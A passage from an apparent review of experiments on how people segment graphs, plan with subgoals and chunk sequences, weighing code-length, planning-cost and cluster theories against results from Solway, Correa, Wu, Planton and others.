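If people link things that merely occur close together, they should accept some moves that never happened. Benjamin and colleagues tested this with 727 people, who listened to tones or syllables at about four per second. The 12 sounds formed two communities of six. In one version, nearly every possible move within a community occurred. In the other two, the researchers removed one or two connections from each sound. People then heard pairs of four-sound sequences and chose the one in each pair that better matched the stream. One sequence contained only familiar moves within a community, and the other usually had a different kind of move in the middle.

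People rejected unheard moves between communities in all three versions. For unheard moves within a community, they chose at chance, as if these were no less familiar than the moves they had heard. With one connection removed, they even judged these unheard moves more familiar than moves they had heard between communities, but this preference was only marginal with two connections removed. Choosing at chance is weak evidence that people accepted the unheard moves, because each person had only four such trials in each test, and someone who couldn't do the task would also choose at chance. That explanation is less likely, at least for the group as a whole, because people firmly rejected unheard moves between communities.

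The memory-error model fit these choices well. Its predictions had an average correlation of 0.77 with the data, while two random samples of participants correlated at only 0.84 with each other. But the values of *β* that fit well were all at or below about 0.1. Even at 0.1, a listener would link a sound to the right predecessor less than 10 percent of the time, and memory that poor seems too implausible to take the model literally. A simpler measure, the average number of steps a random walk takes from one sound to another, fit equally well. The choices therefore show that people are sensitive to closeness in the graph, but they don't establish that memory errors are the cause.

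Response times have a similar problem. In *Trial-by-trial learning of successor representations in human behavior*, Kahn, Bassett and Daw (2025) note that the memory-error formula is mathematically equivalent to the successor representation, a forecast of how often each state will occur over the next several steps. Someone who looks several steps ahead with perfect memory could therefore have the same expectations as someone who misremembers the past.

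Kahn and colleagues also found that a model that tracked only how common each item had recently been, regardless of what preceded it, predicted response times better than the successor representation did. Combining the two gave the best predictions. Once recency was taken into account, people still responded about 3 percent faster to the second item in a new community than to the first. People therefore probably do form expectations about communities, but these expectations affect response times less than recent repetition does.

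### Whether this is compression

In the memory-error theory, people trade accuracy against effort, so in a loose sense it is a theory of compression. But they save the effort of remembering exactly when each image appeared, and they don't get a shorter description of the graph. The true table of probabilities has 60 entries above zero, four for each image, while the blurred table has all 225 entries above zero and doesn't list the communities.

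A description of the graph would be shorter if it listed the communities. Picking the graph's 30 lines out of 105 possible pairs of images takes about 87 bits. Recording which images belong together takes 17 bits, specifying the three lines missing inside communities takes 12, and specifying the three lines between communities takes 16, for a total of 45. This saving applies only to describing the graph. Once someone knows the graph, an exact record of a random walk takes two bits per move, whether or not the graph has communities.

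People could compress the sounds further by discarding detail. Benjamin and colleagues suggest that listeners may eventually replace the sounds with two community labels and a probability of switching between them. In the version with nearly all connections, this would take about 0.35 bits per sound instead of 2.3. They say their experiment doesn't show such compression and that the idea needs its own test.

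Differences inside a community could help separate the explanations. A person who had stored only labels should expect all moves within a community equally, whereas the memory-error model gives 0.183 for two inner images and 0.095 for the two border images. The ring result favors graded expectations, though people might still use labels when a graph has clear groups. A more direct test would leave the previous image on the screen so that nobody has to remember it. The slowing at crossings should then shrink or disappear if the communities come from memory errors, but remain if people are compressing the map.

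### A break is not yet a subtask

Participants in these experiments have no destination, and the computer chooses every move, so dividing the stream can't help them plan a route or shorten the code for one. In Solway and colleagues' theory, a subtask includes a policy for reaching its end point. A person who presses a key at a crossing has noticed a change but hasn't shown that they know how to bring it about.

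The same key presses can therefore support different theories. *Discovery of hierarchical representations for efficient planning* uses them to test a model in which people discover hierarchies that help them plan, while the memory-error model involves no planning. Kahn and colleagues leave open whether the expectations behind the response times also guide people's choices when they later plan a route through the graph. Answering that requires tasks in which people choose their own moves. In these tasks, a preference for routes through particular bottlenecks can show whether people use the divisions they perceive.

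## Planning experiments on maps and puzzles

Solway and colleagues ran four experiments in which people planned their own routes. Three experiments used an imaginary town, and one used the Tower of Hanoi. On each map, the division with the shortest code has its boundaries at bottlenecks, so people who use this division should treat the bottlenecks differently from other places.

### A town with one bottleneck

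Forty people learned the layout of the ten-location town described earlier, in which a single line connects two halves. They learned it without seeing a map, by spending 40 to 55 minutes looking at ten shuffled icons, one of them highlighted, and picking out its three neighbors. All the locations had three neighbors and came up equally often on average, so the two at the bottleneck did not stand out. Before making any deliveries, people chose a location for a bus stop, which they could then reach from anywhere in one step. After adjusting for chance, the two bottleneck locations were people's first choice 4.4 times as often as the others. This corresponds to about 21 of the 40 people, compared with eight if everyone had guessed.

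People had clearly learned something about the overall shape of the town from its local connections. But they didn't need subtasks to choose a good place for the bus stop. The bottleneck locations are 1.9 steps from the other nine on average, while the rest are 2.3 or 2.9 steps away, so anyone with a rough sense of distance should put the bus stop at a bottleneck. A bus stop that people can jump to is also a kind of teleporter, and in Correa and colleagues' study, answers about teleporting were only moderately correlated with answers about subgoals.

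In the next experiment, ten people made deliveries in a town of 19 locations, whose two halves met at a single location, the bottleneck. Solway and colleagues showed them the map regularly, to find out how people would plan with it. On some trials, people saw only the locations' icons, in random order, with a start and a destination marked. They had to click either on all the locations along a shortest path, in any order, or on just one of them. When the trip went from one half to the other, they tended to click on the bottleneck first or to choose it as their single location. Solway and colleagues conclude that people first plan how to get from one region to another and fill in the steps later. However, the bottleneck was also the safest answer, since every shortest path between the halves goes through it, and people found out after each trial whether they had been right.

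Response times provide better evidence. Twenty-one people saw a start A, a destination B and a third location C, and said whether their route would include C. They were right 98 percent of the time, and they gave correct answers faster when C was the bottleneck than when it was next to the bottleneck. A habit of saying yes to the bottleneck probably doesn't explain this, because the comparison includes trips within one half, for which the right answer was no. Solway and colleagues also couldn't explain the difference by how often each location had come up. People might have answered the bottleneck questions by checking whether A and B were in the same half, without planning a route, but they would still need to know the halves.

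In the last experiment, 35 people solved three-disk Tower of Hanoi problems for 20 minutes. They earned two cents for each solution and three more if they used the fewest possible moves. Some problems had two equally short solutions, one crossing a single boundary between regions and the other crossing two. Seventeen people mostly took the route with one crossing, seven mostly took the other, and 11 had no majority either way. If people had no preference, there would be about a 3 percent chance that at least 17 of the 24 would favor the single crossing.

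Of the four experiments, only this one had people choose between complete routes of equal length, and its result is the least decisive. Crossing a boundary in this puzzle means moving the most restricted disk. The experiment used colored beads of equal size instead of disks, so every move took the same physical effort. But a player who always tries to move the most restricted bead straight to its target would also cross only once. Donnarumma and colleagues' calculation showed that people might also avoid bottlenecks because these states rarely come to mind.

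### The same ring with different trips

People could have produced Solway and colleagues' results by noticing bottlenecks, for whatever reason. *Discovery of hierarchical representations for efficient planning* reports experiments on a map without bottlenecks, where only people's tasks or rewards could favor one way of dividing it over another.

The theory behind these experiments is that people infer hidden clusters of states from experience. Its model assumes that connections are dense inside a cluster, that a trip is more likely to end in the cluster where it started, and that states in the same cluster pay similar rewards. Before seeing any data, it favors a moderate number of clusters. The probability of a grouping *H* after data *D* is then

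*P*(*H*|*D*) ∝ *P*(*D*|*H*) × *P*(*H*)

Taking negative logarithms turns the right-hand side into *L*(*D*|*H*) + *L*(*H*), the sum that MDL minimizes. The most probable grouping therefore gives the shortest description of the map, trips and rewards the person has experienced. In Solway and colleagues' theory, by contrast, the best division shortens the description of the solutions. The model simulates each person by drawing one grouping at random according to these probabilities. The simulated person plans a route from cluster to cluster before working out the individual moves, and so prefers routes that cross few cluster boundaries.

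In the simplest test, 87 people learned a subway with ten stations in a ring, numbered here from 1 to 10 in order. They practiced going from 1 to 3, from 4 to 6 and from 10 to 7, 20 times each, and made 20 trips between random stations. This practice should create the clusters 1–3, 4–6 and 7–10. People then had to go from 6 to 1, which takes five moves in either direction. Going through 5 crosses one cluster boundary, while going through 7 crosses two. The researchers recorded only the first move, and 58 people went toward 5.

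Other groups had a ring of nine stations, where the route with fewer boundaries was one move longer than the other route. Some groups could see the whole map while they planned. The table gives the results for people whose training favored the direction through station 5.

| Ring | Training | Whole map visible | People | Went toward station 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten stations | Repeated trips | No | 87 | 67% |
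| Nine stations, with station 5 on the longer route | Repeated trips | No | 78 | 68% |
| Ten stations | Repeated trips | Yes | 77 | 66% |
| Nine stations, with station 5 on the longer route | Repeated trips | Yes | 119 | 44% |
| Ten stations | Equal rewards within a cluster | Yes | 174 | 59% |

Among people who saw the same map but practiced only random trips, 23 percent of one group and 25 percent of another took the longer route. Practicing repeated trips nearly doubled that rate, to 44 percent, even though people could see both routes. But the model predicted that most people would make this mistake, and most did not. Training designed to create helpful clusters also led to no better choices than random practice.

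People might prefer the practiced direction because a particular move has become a habit. To test this, the researchers gave 127 people a different set of practice trips on the ring of ten stations, so that going from station 6 to station 1 would cross three boundaries through 5 and two through 7. By the third test, 75 people went toward 7. When the researchers switched to the practice trips from the original experiment, the preference shifted toward 5. A simple association between stations 5 and 6 can't explain this, because station 6 was no more likely to occur with 7 than with 5 in the first set of trips.

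People may prefer familiar connections without dividing the ring into clusters. These experiments don't exclude this simpler explanation, because it predicts the same choices. The boundaries lie exactly on the connections that none of the repeated trips uses. On the original ring, the route through 5 has one such connection and the route through 7 has two. With the other set of trips, the route through 5 has three and the route through 7 has two.

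The experiment with rewards avoids this problem, since its practice trips did not favor any connection. People saw a ring of gold mines in which all the mines in a cluster paid the same amount. On some trials they could choose any mine, and on others they were assigned one. The amounts changed frequently, so no part of the ring was consistently better. On the final trip from 6 to 1, rewards were irrelevant because the destination was fixed, but 102 of the 174 people still took the route that crossed fewer cluster boundaries. This result is hard to explain as a way of reducing the computation needed for planning or shortening the code for routes, but it is weaker than the others (*p* = 0.03). The map showed the payments, so people may have just grouped mines that displayed the same number.

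Solway and colleagues' theory doesn't predict the clusters on the ring. *Discovery of hierarchical representations for efficient planning* rules the theory out on the ground that its set of tasks is fixed, but that reason is insufficient, because the general theory can use any set of tasks. Even if the theory took the practiced trips into account, though, the clusters would not shorten the code. The three repeated trips take seven bits on the undivided ring and ten with the clusters, since none of these trips leaves its cluster and the unused subtasks only add options. Repeating a trip doesn't change this, because a person who faces the same task again can reuse its whole policy. For all 90 possible trips, the clusters raise the total from 250 bits to about 330. If people do form these clusters, they aren't doing it to shorten the code for their routes.

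### Subgoals that make planning cheaper

People might divide tasks to reduce the computation needed to find a plan, rather than the memory needed to store it. Correa and colleagues propose that people choose subgoals that reduce this computation without making their routes much longer. In their example, someone has to get from work to the post office, a trip they have rarely made. If they know a café roughly on the way, it may be easier to plan a route to the café and another from there.

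The theory has three levels. At the lowest level, a search procedure looks for a path from a state *s* to a subgoal *z*. If |*π*| is the length of the path it finds and *t* is the number of search steps it takes, the value of this part of the plan is

*R*(*s*, *z*) = −(average |*π*| + average *t*)

At the next level, the person combines such parts into a complete plan for reaching the goal *g*. Each part can end at any subgoal in the available set *Z*, or at *g* itself:

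*V*(*s*, *g*) = max over *z* of [*R*(*s*, *z*) + *V*(*z*, *g*)]

where *V*(*g*, *g*) is zero. At the highest level, the person chooses the set of subgoals with the best average value over all the trips that might come up:

*V*(*Z*) = Σ *p*(*s*, *g*) × *V*(*s*, *g*)

Here *p*(*s*, *g*) is the probability of a trip from *s* to *g*.

How much a subgoal shortens planning depends on how the person searches. Breadth-first search checks every state one move away, then every state two moves away, and so on until it reaches the goal. On a large open grid, 145 squares lie within eight moves of the start, but only 41 lie within four. Finding a goal eight moves away can therefore take up to 145 search steps, while finding the midpoint and then searching again from there takes up to 82. Adding the eight moves of the route itself brings these maximums to 153 and 90. A subgoal that is slightly out of the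 way can also help. If it is five moves from both the start and the goal, the route grows from eight moves to ten, but each search covers at most 61 squares, so search steps and moves together total at most 132.

These totals give one step of search the same weight as one move. This may be reasonable in an experiment where a move is a key press. For someone walking across a city, a little extra thought should take much less effort than a detour, so the best subgoals might be different.

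Correa and colleagues also consider iterative deepening, which tries every path of one move, then starts again and tries every path of up to two moves, and so on. It repeats a lot of work but has to store only the current path. It resembles a strategy that the psychologist Adriaan de Groot observed in chess players. A subgoal at the midpoint makes both iterative deepening and breadth-first search faster. It doesn't help a planner who wanders at random, because having to visit a particular place first can only delay reaching the goal.

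The savings on the grid come from a single trip. In Solway and colleagues' code, a subtask used only once saves nothing, because the code must contain both the subtask's policy and a call to it. In Correa and colleagues' theory, people plan each trip separately and never reuse a stored solution. The two theories therefore give entirely different reasons for having subtasks, though the same subtasks can still be best under both.

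### Why the town could not separate the theories

In the ten-location town, the division with the shortest code has its border at the two bottleneck locations. Each also lies on 65 percent of the shortest paths, counting trips that start or end there, compared with 33 or 21 percent for the other locations. Stopping at such a place rarely lengthens a route and often splits a long search into two shorter ones. Correa and colleagues found that their theory, Solway and colleagues' theory and the cluster model all favored the bottleneck. People's choice of the same places therefore supports all three and can't show which is right.

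To find maps on which the theories' predictions differ, Correa and colleagues compared the predictions on all 11,117 connected graphs with eight states. They also included three rules of thumb that make no claim about why subgoals are useful. Betweenness counts how often a state lies on shortest paths, and degree counts its neighbors. QCut splits the graph into two groups that are weakly connected to each other and favors states near the split.

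On average over these graphs, the planning-cost theory with iterative deepening agreed closely with betweenness, and the version with random search agreed closely with degree. Solway and colleagues' theory and the cluster model each made predictions unlike any of the others. Some of the differences appear when the bottleneck is a single state, as in the town of 19 locations. A division must put that state on one side, so the border between the two sides also includes neighboring states on the other, whereas the planning-cost theory can favor the bottleneck alone. In graphs with no bottleneck, the planning-cost theory favors states that are close to everything else.

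### Thirty irregular maps

Correa and colleagues drew 30 graphs at random from the 1,676 that had at least ten trips of three or more moves. Of 952 participants, they kept the 806 who navigated well enough, which left between 21 and 30 for each graph. The eight locations appeared in random positions around a circle, so distances on the screen didn't help. During a trip, people saw only the connections from their current location, but after every fourth trip they saw all the connections.

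People made 30 trips of at least two moves, alternating with 30 trips of a single move. Correa and colleagues chose the short trips to increase visits to locations that people would otherwise have visited less. In pilot studies, the locations people visited most were also the ones the theory favored, so a person who simply named a familiar place would have seemed to support the theory. People learned the maps fairly well. They took 36 percent more moves than necessary in the first half of the long trips and 20 percent more in the second half.

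Afterward, they answered the questions described earlier about subgoals, places along the way and teleporting. The first two questions were about ten specific trips, and the teleporting question came once and did not mention a trip. The table shows how much better each account predicted the answers than random choice did. The numbers are likelihood-ratio statistics (twice the gain in log-likelihood), so higher is better.

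| Account | Subgoal | Place along the way | Teleporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Betweenness | 5,598 | 4,666 | 307 |
| Planning cost, iterative deepening | 5,183 | 3,941 | 156 |
| Planning cost, breadth-first search | 4,413 | 3,403 | 55 |
| Shortest code (Solway and colleagues) | 3,930 | 3,073 | 114 |
| Hidden clusters | 3,679 | 3,056 | 102 |
| Number of visits during practice | 3,223 | 2,673 | 103 |
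| Degree | 2,534 | 1,923 | 116 |
| QCut | 1,504 | 1,236 | 1 |
| Planning cost, random search | 687 | 1,822 | 40 |

With so many answers, almost any sensible account beats chance, so only the differences between accounts matter. The planning-cost theory fit better than the shortest code on all three questions when the search procedure was iterative deepening. Correa and colleagues had registered this comparison in advance, so they did not pick a favorable rival afterward. But the advantage depends on the search procedure. With breadth-first search, the planning-cost theory fit the question about teleporting worse than the shortest code did. With random search, it was the worst account of people's subgoals. The experiment doesn't show which procedure people use, because most of their search happens in their heads.

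The poor fit of random search is also a problem for McNamee and colleagues, whose theory measures the bits needed to describe a random search. The two theories differ, but both connect good subgoals with degree when the search is random. The McNamee theory has some other support from students at the University of Toronto, who had imagined walking between places on their campus. The longer the route, the more time they saved compared with actually walking it. The theory produced a similar pattern in simulated trips through London's Soho. But McNamee and colleagues had no detailed map of the campus, so they could not test whether the students divided it in the way that is best under the theory.

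### What the comparison says about short codes

The code-length theory had some disadvantages in this comparison. Correa and colleagues' version of it required most maps to have a division and gave all the states on the division's border the same score. The planning-cost theory gave each state its own score, so it could capture a mild preference for one place over another. The result counts against the version of the code-length theory tested here, but one that scored each state by the bits it saves might do better.

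The success of betweenness is also ambiguous. Correa and colleagues suggest that people use it as an easy substitute for working out planning costs, since the two make similar predictions. But betweenness measures how often a place appears in finished solutions, which are what people compress according to the code-length theory. A place that appears in many solutions is a natural candidate for reuse. Betweenness is also not that easy to calculate exactly, because doing so requires the shortest paths for every trip. People could estimate it by remembering where they have been, but the number of visits to each place fit their answers much worse than betweenness did.

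Two of the questions may favor betweenness even if people don't prefer particular subgoals. Suppose someone answers the question about a place along the way by naming a random location on a shortest route. Over many trips, this person will name places roughly in proportion to how often they lie on shortest paths. The accounts in the table give each location a single score for all trips, so they can't distinguish a preference for a subgoal from the location just being on the way.

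The question about teleporting avoids this problem, and betweenness still fit best, followed by planning cost with iterative deepening. But as with the bus stop, a central place is a useful choice even without any subtasks. Correa and colleagues also tested the theories on the routes people took during practice. When several routes were equally short, betweenness again predicted people's choices best, and planning cost with iterative deepening did best among the theories that explain why subgoals are useful. These choices are more direct evidence because people made them before being asked about subgoals, although an on-screen message had told them that setting subgoals might help.

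A preference for such routes could also develop through practice. Li and McClelland (2025), in *Learning to Decompose*, trained neural networks to produce shortest paths on the same 30 graphs. When a trip had several shortest paths, they showed the networks each one equally often. On new trips, the networks still tended to choose the path whose locations had higher betweenness, even when extra short trips evened out how often each location appeared. Networks trained on random walks or Hamiltonian paths did not develop the preference, so learning the connections alone was not enough.

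The networks learned from many solutions, without calculating how much computation planning would take or being told to look for subgoals. Places that appeared in many of those solutions influenced the networks' choices on other trips. A network that learns to give the correct next step a high probability is also learning a short code for the solutions, because more probable steps can be given shorter codes. The preference for high-betweenness routes is therefore compatible with compression as well as with reducing the computation needed for planning.

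A preference for high-betweenness routes also doesn't show that someone is planning with subgoals. Li and McClelland tested a type of network that can fill in the locations of a path in any order. It tended to fill in low-betweenness locations first or last and high-betweenness ones partway through the process, whereas someone planning through a central subgoal would probably fill that in first. The networks' preference for high-betweenness routes was strongest early in training and then declined, and Li and McClelland predict that people's preference will also decline as they master a map.

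## Experiments on remembering and producing sequences

When people have to remember or reproduce a fixed sequence, the evidence for chunks comes from the timing of their responses and from their mistakes, because they can't choose between routes as people in the planning experiments could.

### How researchers detect chunks

The usual sign of a chunk is a pause followed by a run of fast responses. The person presumably retrieves or prepares the whole chunk during the pause. *Chunking of Control* (Farooqui, Gezici and Manly, 2023) describes an earlier experiment in which people memorized a list of judgments to make about a series of numbers, such as whether a number was high or low, or odd or even. They were slow on the first judgment, faster on the next two, and slow again on the fourth and seventh, which suggests that they prepared three judgments at a time.

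Mistakes can show the same boundaries. Planton and colleagues cite early studies of memorized button presses in which performance got worse exactly where one large group of presses ended and the next began. A person who retrieves three items as one unit should also tend to remember all of them or none, but this pattern is ambiguous because a moment's inattention during learning could also make someone forget several neighboring items.

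People usually take longer to start a long sequence than a short one, but the difference shrinks with practice, as if they had fewer units to prepare. Experienced typists start long and short real words about equally quickly, but they start long nonsense words more slowly than short ones. In *Repetition costs in sequence chunking*, Brown and Koch (2023) had 40 people perform a sequence of three key presses and another of six from memory. Repeating a sequence, instead of switching to the other one, made people slower to start the long sequence relative to the short one. Brown and Koch suggest that people plan more of a long sequence in advance when they repeat it, but leave the later chunks until they reach them when they switch. A slow start may therefore mean that someone is planning further ahead, even if the number of chunks is the same.

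Different chunks can also produce the same timing data. Suppose someone types the sequence M, O, K, O, K, M many times. The table shows invented response times, in milliseconds, for two ways of typing it.

| | M | O | K | O | K | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1, half of trials: MO, KOKM | 500 | 300 | 500 | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| Person 1, other half: MOKO, KM | 500 | 300 | 300 | 300 | 500 | 300 |
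| Person 1, average | 500 | 300 | 400 | 300 | 400 | 300 |
| Person 2, every trial: MO, KO, KM | 500 | 300 | 400 | 300 | 400 | 300 |

The first person always uses two chunks and the second always uses three, but their averages are identical. Single trials could distinguish them, because the first person never pauses at both places in the same trial, but response times vary so much from press to press that this pattern can be hard to see. Farooqui and colleagues show in a simulation that averaging can even hide the pauses altogether. If people divide a long sequence in many different ways, the average response time just rises gradually after the first response.

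In *Chunking as a function of sequence length*, Tosatto, Fagot and colleagues (2024) acknowledge that researchers have no agreed method for finding chunks. They trained baboons to touch a series of locations on a screen and marked a chunk boundary wherever the response time rose significantly from one location to the next. The largest average chunk size was just above three locations when unusually fast and slow responses were excluded, and about 3.5 when they were included. Claims that chunks became longer or shorter are therefore safer than claims about exactly where they begin.

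### Merging key presses to respond faster

Wu, Éltető and colleagues (2023), in *Chunking as a rational solution to the speed–accuracy trade-off*, propose that people form chunks because they can respond faster to something they already expect. Their task has four cues, A, B, C and D, each with its own key, and people press the matching key whenever a cue appears. The model starts with the four keys as separate units. It finds the pair of units that most often occur in succession, such as A and B, and keeps the merged unit AB if doing so reduces

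Loss = *w* × *RT* + (1 − *w*) × *Err*

where *RT* is the average response time and *Err* is the error rate. The weight *w* is zero for someone who cares only about accuracy and one for someone who cares only about speed. The model then repeats the process with the new set of units, so AB and C can later become ABC.

To predict response times, Wu and colleagues assume that evidence for each key builds up until one of the keys reaches a threshold. The more a person expects a key, the closer it starts to the threshold. With their settings, a correct response to a key with probability *P* takes an average of about

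*T* = 2 − 2 ln *P*

in the model's units of time. This is about 4.8 if all four keys are equally likely. Inside a chunk, the model treats the next key as certain, so *T* falls to 2. But if the cue then calls for a different key, the expected one usually reaches the threshold first, and the person makes an error.

Wu and colleagues present this as a theory of speed, but it is also close to a theory of compression. In the formula, response time rises linearly with code length, by about 1.4 units for each extra bit, so someone who shortens the code for the sequence responds faster. The code is lossy, though, because a person who treats B as certain after A cannot represent A followed by C.

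In the first experiment, 122 people each responded to 1,000 cues. During the middle 600, one group saw random cues, another saw a random mixture of AB, C and D, and a third saw a random mixture of ABC and D. Before and after this training, all three groups saw the same kind of sequence, in which some cues often followed others but none always did.

Training changed response times where the model predicted. After subtracting the general effect of practice, responses to B following A sped up by 0.41 standard deviations more in the AB group than in the random group, and by 0.31 more in the ABC group. Responses to C following B sped up by 0.20 more in the ABC group than in the random group, but by 0.23 less in the AB group. Wu and colleagues concede that simple associations between cues are hard to rule out as an explanation, but the AB group's slower response to C is evidence against it. C followed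 B a third of the time in their training and only a quarter of the time in random training, so people who merely learned which cue tends to follow which should not have slowed relative to the random group. Treating C as the start of a new unit might explain the slowing.

Wu and colleagues also used each person's response times to sort presses into fast ones within chunks and slow ones between chunks. By this measure, both trained groups used AB as a chunk about 59 more times during training than the random group did. This is weak evidence, because A and B appeared together about 150 times in the trained groups' sequences and fewer than 40 times in the random group's. The final blocks allow a fairer comparison because everyone saw the same kind of sequence. In those blocks, each trained group's use of AB had risen by about seven more chunks than the random group's.

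One prediction failed in the ABC group. Responses to B and C should have become more alike, since both come after the start of the chunk, but Wu and colleagues found no significant increase in similarity. They suggest that people may speed up by different amounts at different positions in a chunk.

In the second experiment, Wu and colleagues kept the sequence the same but told one group to be as fast as possible during training and the other to be as accurate as possible. No part of the sequence was fully predictable, so relying on any chunk would sometimes lead to an error. Among the 90 people analyzed, the fast group responded about 82 milliseconds faster during training and made more errors. Afterward, when both groups were told to be fast and accurate, the fast group's advantage on common pairs of cues had grown by 0.24 standard deviations more than the accurate group's. The fast group's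 responses to the second and third cues in common runs of three had also become more alike.

This suggests that the chunks people form depend on their priorities as well as on the regularities in a sequence. It's less clear that the fast group formed more chunks. Wu and colleagues argue that associations can't explain the difference between the groups, but two people with the same graded expectations could rely on them to different degrees, with the one in a hurry taking more risks. Wu and colleagues also didn't fit rival models to the data. They excluded 13 people from the fast group for being too slow and ten from the accurate group for making too many errors, so the remaining groups might have differed in ways unrelated to the instruction.

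### Program length as a predictor of memory

Planton and colleagues' mental language can describe a pattern without listing its items, unlike Wu and colleagues' chunks, which are particular runs of keys. Planton and colleagues adapted the language from one they had used for sequences of positions around an octagon, so they had little freedom to fit it to the new experiments. This makes a good prediction more impressive. They measure a sequence's complexity by the length of its shortest formula in the language, weighting instructions and digits differently.

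Researchers played each sequence repeatedly, then occasionally replaced one sound with the other and asked people to respond when they noticed. A score in milliseconds combined response times with errors, so a higher score meant worse performance. With ten sequences of 16 sounds each, complexity had a correlation of 0.98 with the average score and 0.94 with people's ratings of complexity. For the most complex patterns, people noticed as few as 41 percent of the wrong sounds. With 12 sequences of 12 sounds, the correlations fell to 0.63 and 0.61.

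A simpler explanation is that people learn how often each sound follows the other and notice when something improbable happens. Planton and colleagues call the improbability of the wrong sound its "surprise" and tested it alongside program length. The table shows how much the score changed with each unit of complexity and each unit of surprise when the analysis included both.

| Items in each sequence | Change per unit of complexity (ms) | Change per unit of surprise (ms) |
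|---|---|---|
| 16 sounds | +52 | +7 (not significant) |
| 12 sounds | +24 | −43 |
| 8 sounds | +11 | −32 |
| 8 sounds or images | +25 | −37 |
| 6 sounds | +1 (not significant) | −15 |

Program length had its largest effect on the longest sequences and no detectable effect on the shortest. Planton and colleagues had expected it to matter less for short sequences, because people can hold a few sounds in memory without compressing them. People may compress a sequence only when they need to. Sequence length can't be the whole explanation, because the effect differed considerably between the two experiments that used eight-item sequences.

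Program length also predicted performance better than six earlier measures of complexity. Researchers had previously counted the runs of identical items or measured how much a sequence changes from one item to the next. One such measure of change is three times as large for AAABBBAAABBB as for AAABBB, although the two have the same complexity in the mental language. An earlier approach closer to the theory came from an experiment in which people described rows of eight symbols. The more words a row took to describe on average, the less accurately people reproduced it.

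The mental language doesn't capture everything that makes a sequence hard. People found ABBAABABBAAB harder than its formula predicts, both when they rated it and when they listened for wrong sounds. The sequence is six sounds played twice, and the theory adds little or no complexity for the repetition. Across the 12-sound sequences, the theory's errors in predicting ratings correlated with its errors in predicting detection, so it misses something consistent about these patterns.

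Complexity also affected how well people noticed a third sound that never belonged to any sequence. They could recognize this sound without remembering the pattern, yet their scores still correlated with complexity at 0.72 in the 16-sound experiment. The effect was about a tenth as large as for ordinary wrong sounds. Planton and colleagues suggest that holding a complex pattern in mind takes attention away from listening, or that people respond more slowly to anything unusual when they can't predict what comes next.

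### A code that depends on past learning

Planton and colleagues' language gives a sequence the same complexity for everyone. A person who has already learned part of a sequence should find it easier, and *Path-dependent program induction under resource constraints explains human sequence learning* proposes a model in which the language grows with experience. A program in this model might be "go up three steps from D" or "repeat B four times", and the learner can join such programs together to describe a melody. The learner tries to minimize

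Loss = *d* + *cR*

where *d* is the number of wrong notes when the learner reproduces the melody from the program, *R* is the program's description length, and *c* sets how many wrong notes the learner will accept to make the program shorter. A learner with little memory to spare may therefore store a simplified melody.

The length *R* depends on two libraries of programs the learner has used before. One holds programs from the current melody, and the other holds programs that have been useful across melodies. Each use of a program makes it more probable and so shortens its code. Frequently used programs are also easier to find, since the learner can consider only a limited number of candidates and revise only a few earlier decisions. Two people who have previously learned different melodies could therefore settle on different descriptions of the same melody.

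In the experiment, 96 people each learned five melodies in segments of about 15 notes. They copied a segment note by note, then tried to reproduce it from memory. After five segments, they predicted how the melody would continue. On average, 46 percent of the notes they recalled were wrong, compared with 83 percent for random guessing and 64 percent for a model that used only the previous note.

The wrong notes often made the melody simpler. Errors that a shorter program could explain were about five times as common as the next most common type, in which people copied earlier notes. A learner who minimizes the loss should make such errors, but the category is broad. People who had forgotten part of a melody could also have produced something simple by filling the gap with a plausible run of notes, without having stored a program.

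Responses during recall came in runs that averaged 4.8 notes between pauses. Boundaries between programs in the two-library model predicted slower responses. The estimated effect was about twice as large as the effect for boundaries in a model that stores only repeated notes, but it was much less precise, and the two 95 percent intervals overlapped slightly. Boundaries in a model that stores exact copies of earlier runs predicted faster responses. That model places about four times as many boundaries, most of them inside what the two-library model treats as a single unit.

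The clearest support comes from fitting five models to each person's recall, note by note. The comparison penalized models for having more parameters.

| Model | What it stores for later use | People it fit best |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated notes | Runs of a single note | 3 |
| Exact chunks | Exact copies of earlier runs of notes | 2 |
| Fixed grammar | Nothing | 17 |
| One library | Programs shared by all melodies | 21 |
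| Two libraries | Programs for the current melody and for all melodies | 53 |

Models that can store general patterns did much better than the model that can only copy runs of notes. After the researchers fitted the two-library model to each person's recall, it also best predicted how people would continue a melody. A code based on it would need about 10 bits for a typical continuation, compared with 20.5 bits for a code based on the previous note and 37 bits for one that treated all notes as equally likely. The model was worse at predicting who would make the most errors in this part of the experiment, with a correlation of 0.23.

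The researchers didn't vary the order of learning, so these results don't show directly that it matters. People improved with practice, and the complexity of each segment predicted errors even after accounting for practice. But the fixed grammar, which doesn't change in response to earlier melodies, also helped predict these errors, with a larger estimated effect than the two-library model. A direct test would teach two groups the same melodies in different orders. If the theory is right, the group taught the most reusable patterns first should find the later melodies easier.

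Wu and colleagues' experiment provides weak evidence of such an effect. People who had practiced AB seemed to form the chunk ABC slightly more often than people who had practiced random cues, perhaps because they could build on AB. However, the difference was not quite significant, and ABC also appeared more often in the AB group's training.

### Chunks that save computation

People might form chunks even if they had plenty of room in memory. Soni and Frank (2025), in *Adaptive chunking improves effective working memory capacity*, simulated a brain circuit that could store similar colors as a single blended color. It did better than a circuit without this ability, even when that circuit had enough space for every color. Learning where to put each item and when to retrieve it is hard, and using fewer storage places makes it easier. This can still be seen as compression, because the blended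 color is a shorter, less precise description, but here compression would help with learning rather than make up for a lack of space.

Another reason to divide a sequence of movements is that planning it in parts takes less computation. Ramkumar, Acuna and colleagues (2016), in *Chunking as the result of an efficiency computation trade-off*, point out that movements are smoothest when planned together, but that the computation required grows very quickly with the length of the plan. They treat the computation needed to plan a chunk of *n* movements as proportional to e^*n*. Ten movements then require about 27 units of computation if the animal plans each one separately, 297 if it plans two chunks of five, and 22,026 if it plans all ten together. Chunks of eight, one and one require about 2,986 units, so using more chunks can take more computation if one of them is long. Correa and colleagues'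 theory of subgoals involves the same kind of trade-off, because splitting a trip reduces the computation needed to search for a route.

Ramkumar and colleagues tested the idea on two monkeys that used a joystick to move back and forth between a center and five targets. The monkeys repeated the same ten movements on 51 days, one for about 42,000 trials and the other for about 29,000. The researchers marked the end of a chunk wherever a monkey almost stopped. Both monkeys came to move more smoothly and make fewer stops. One clearly moved to chunks that required more computation in the second half of training, while the other improved mainly by moving more smoothly within its chunks. Neither came to perform the whole sequence as one chunk. On a logarithmic scale, the average computation required stayed at 50 to 60 percent of what a single chunk would require, which is about the amount for two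 chunks of five movements.

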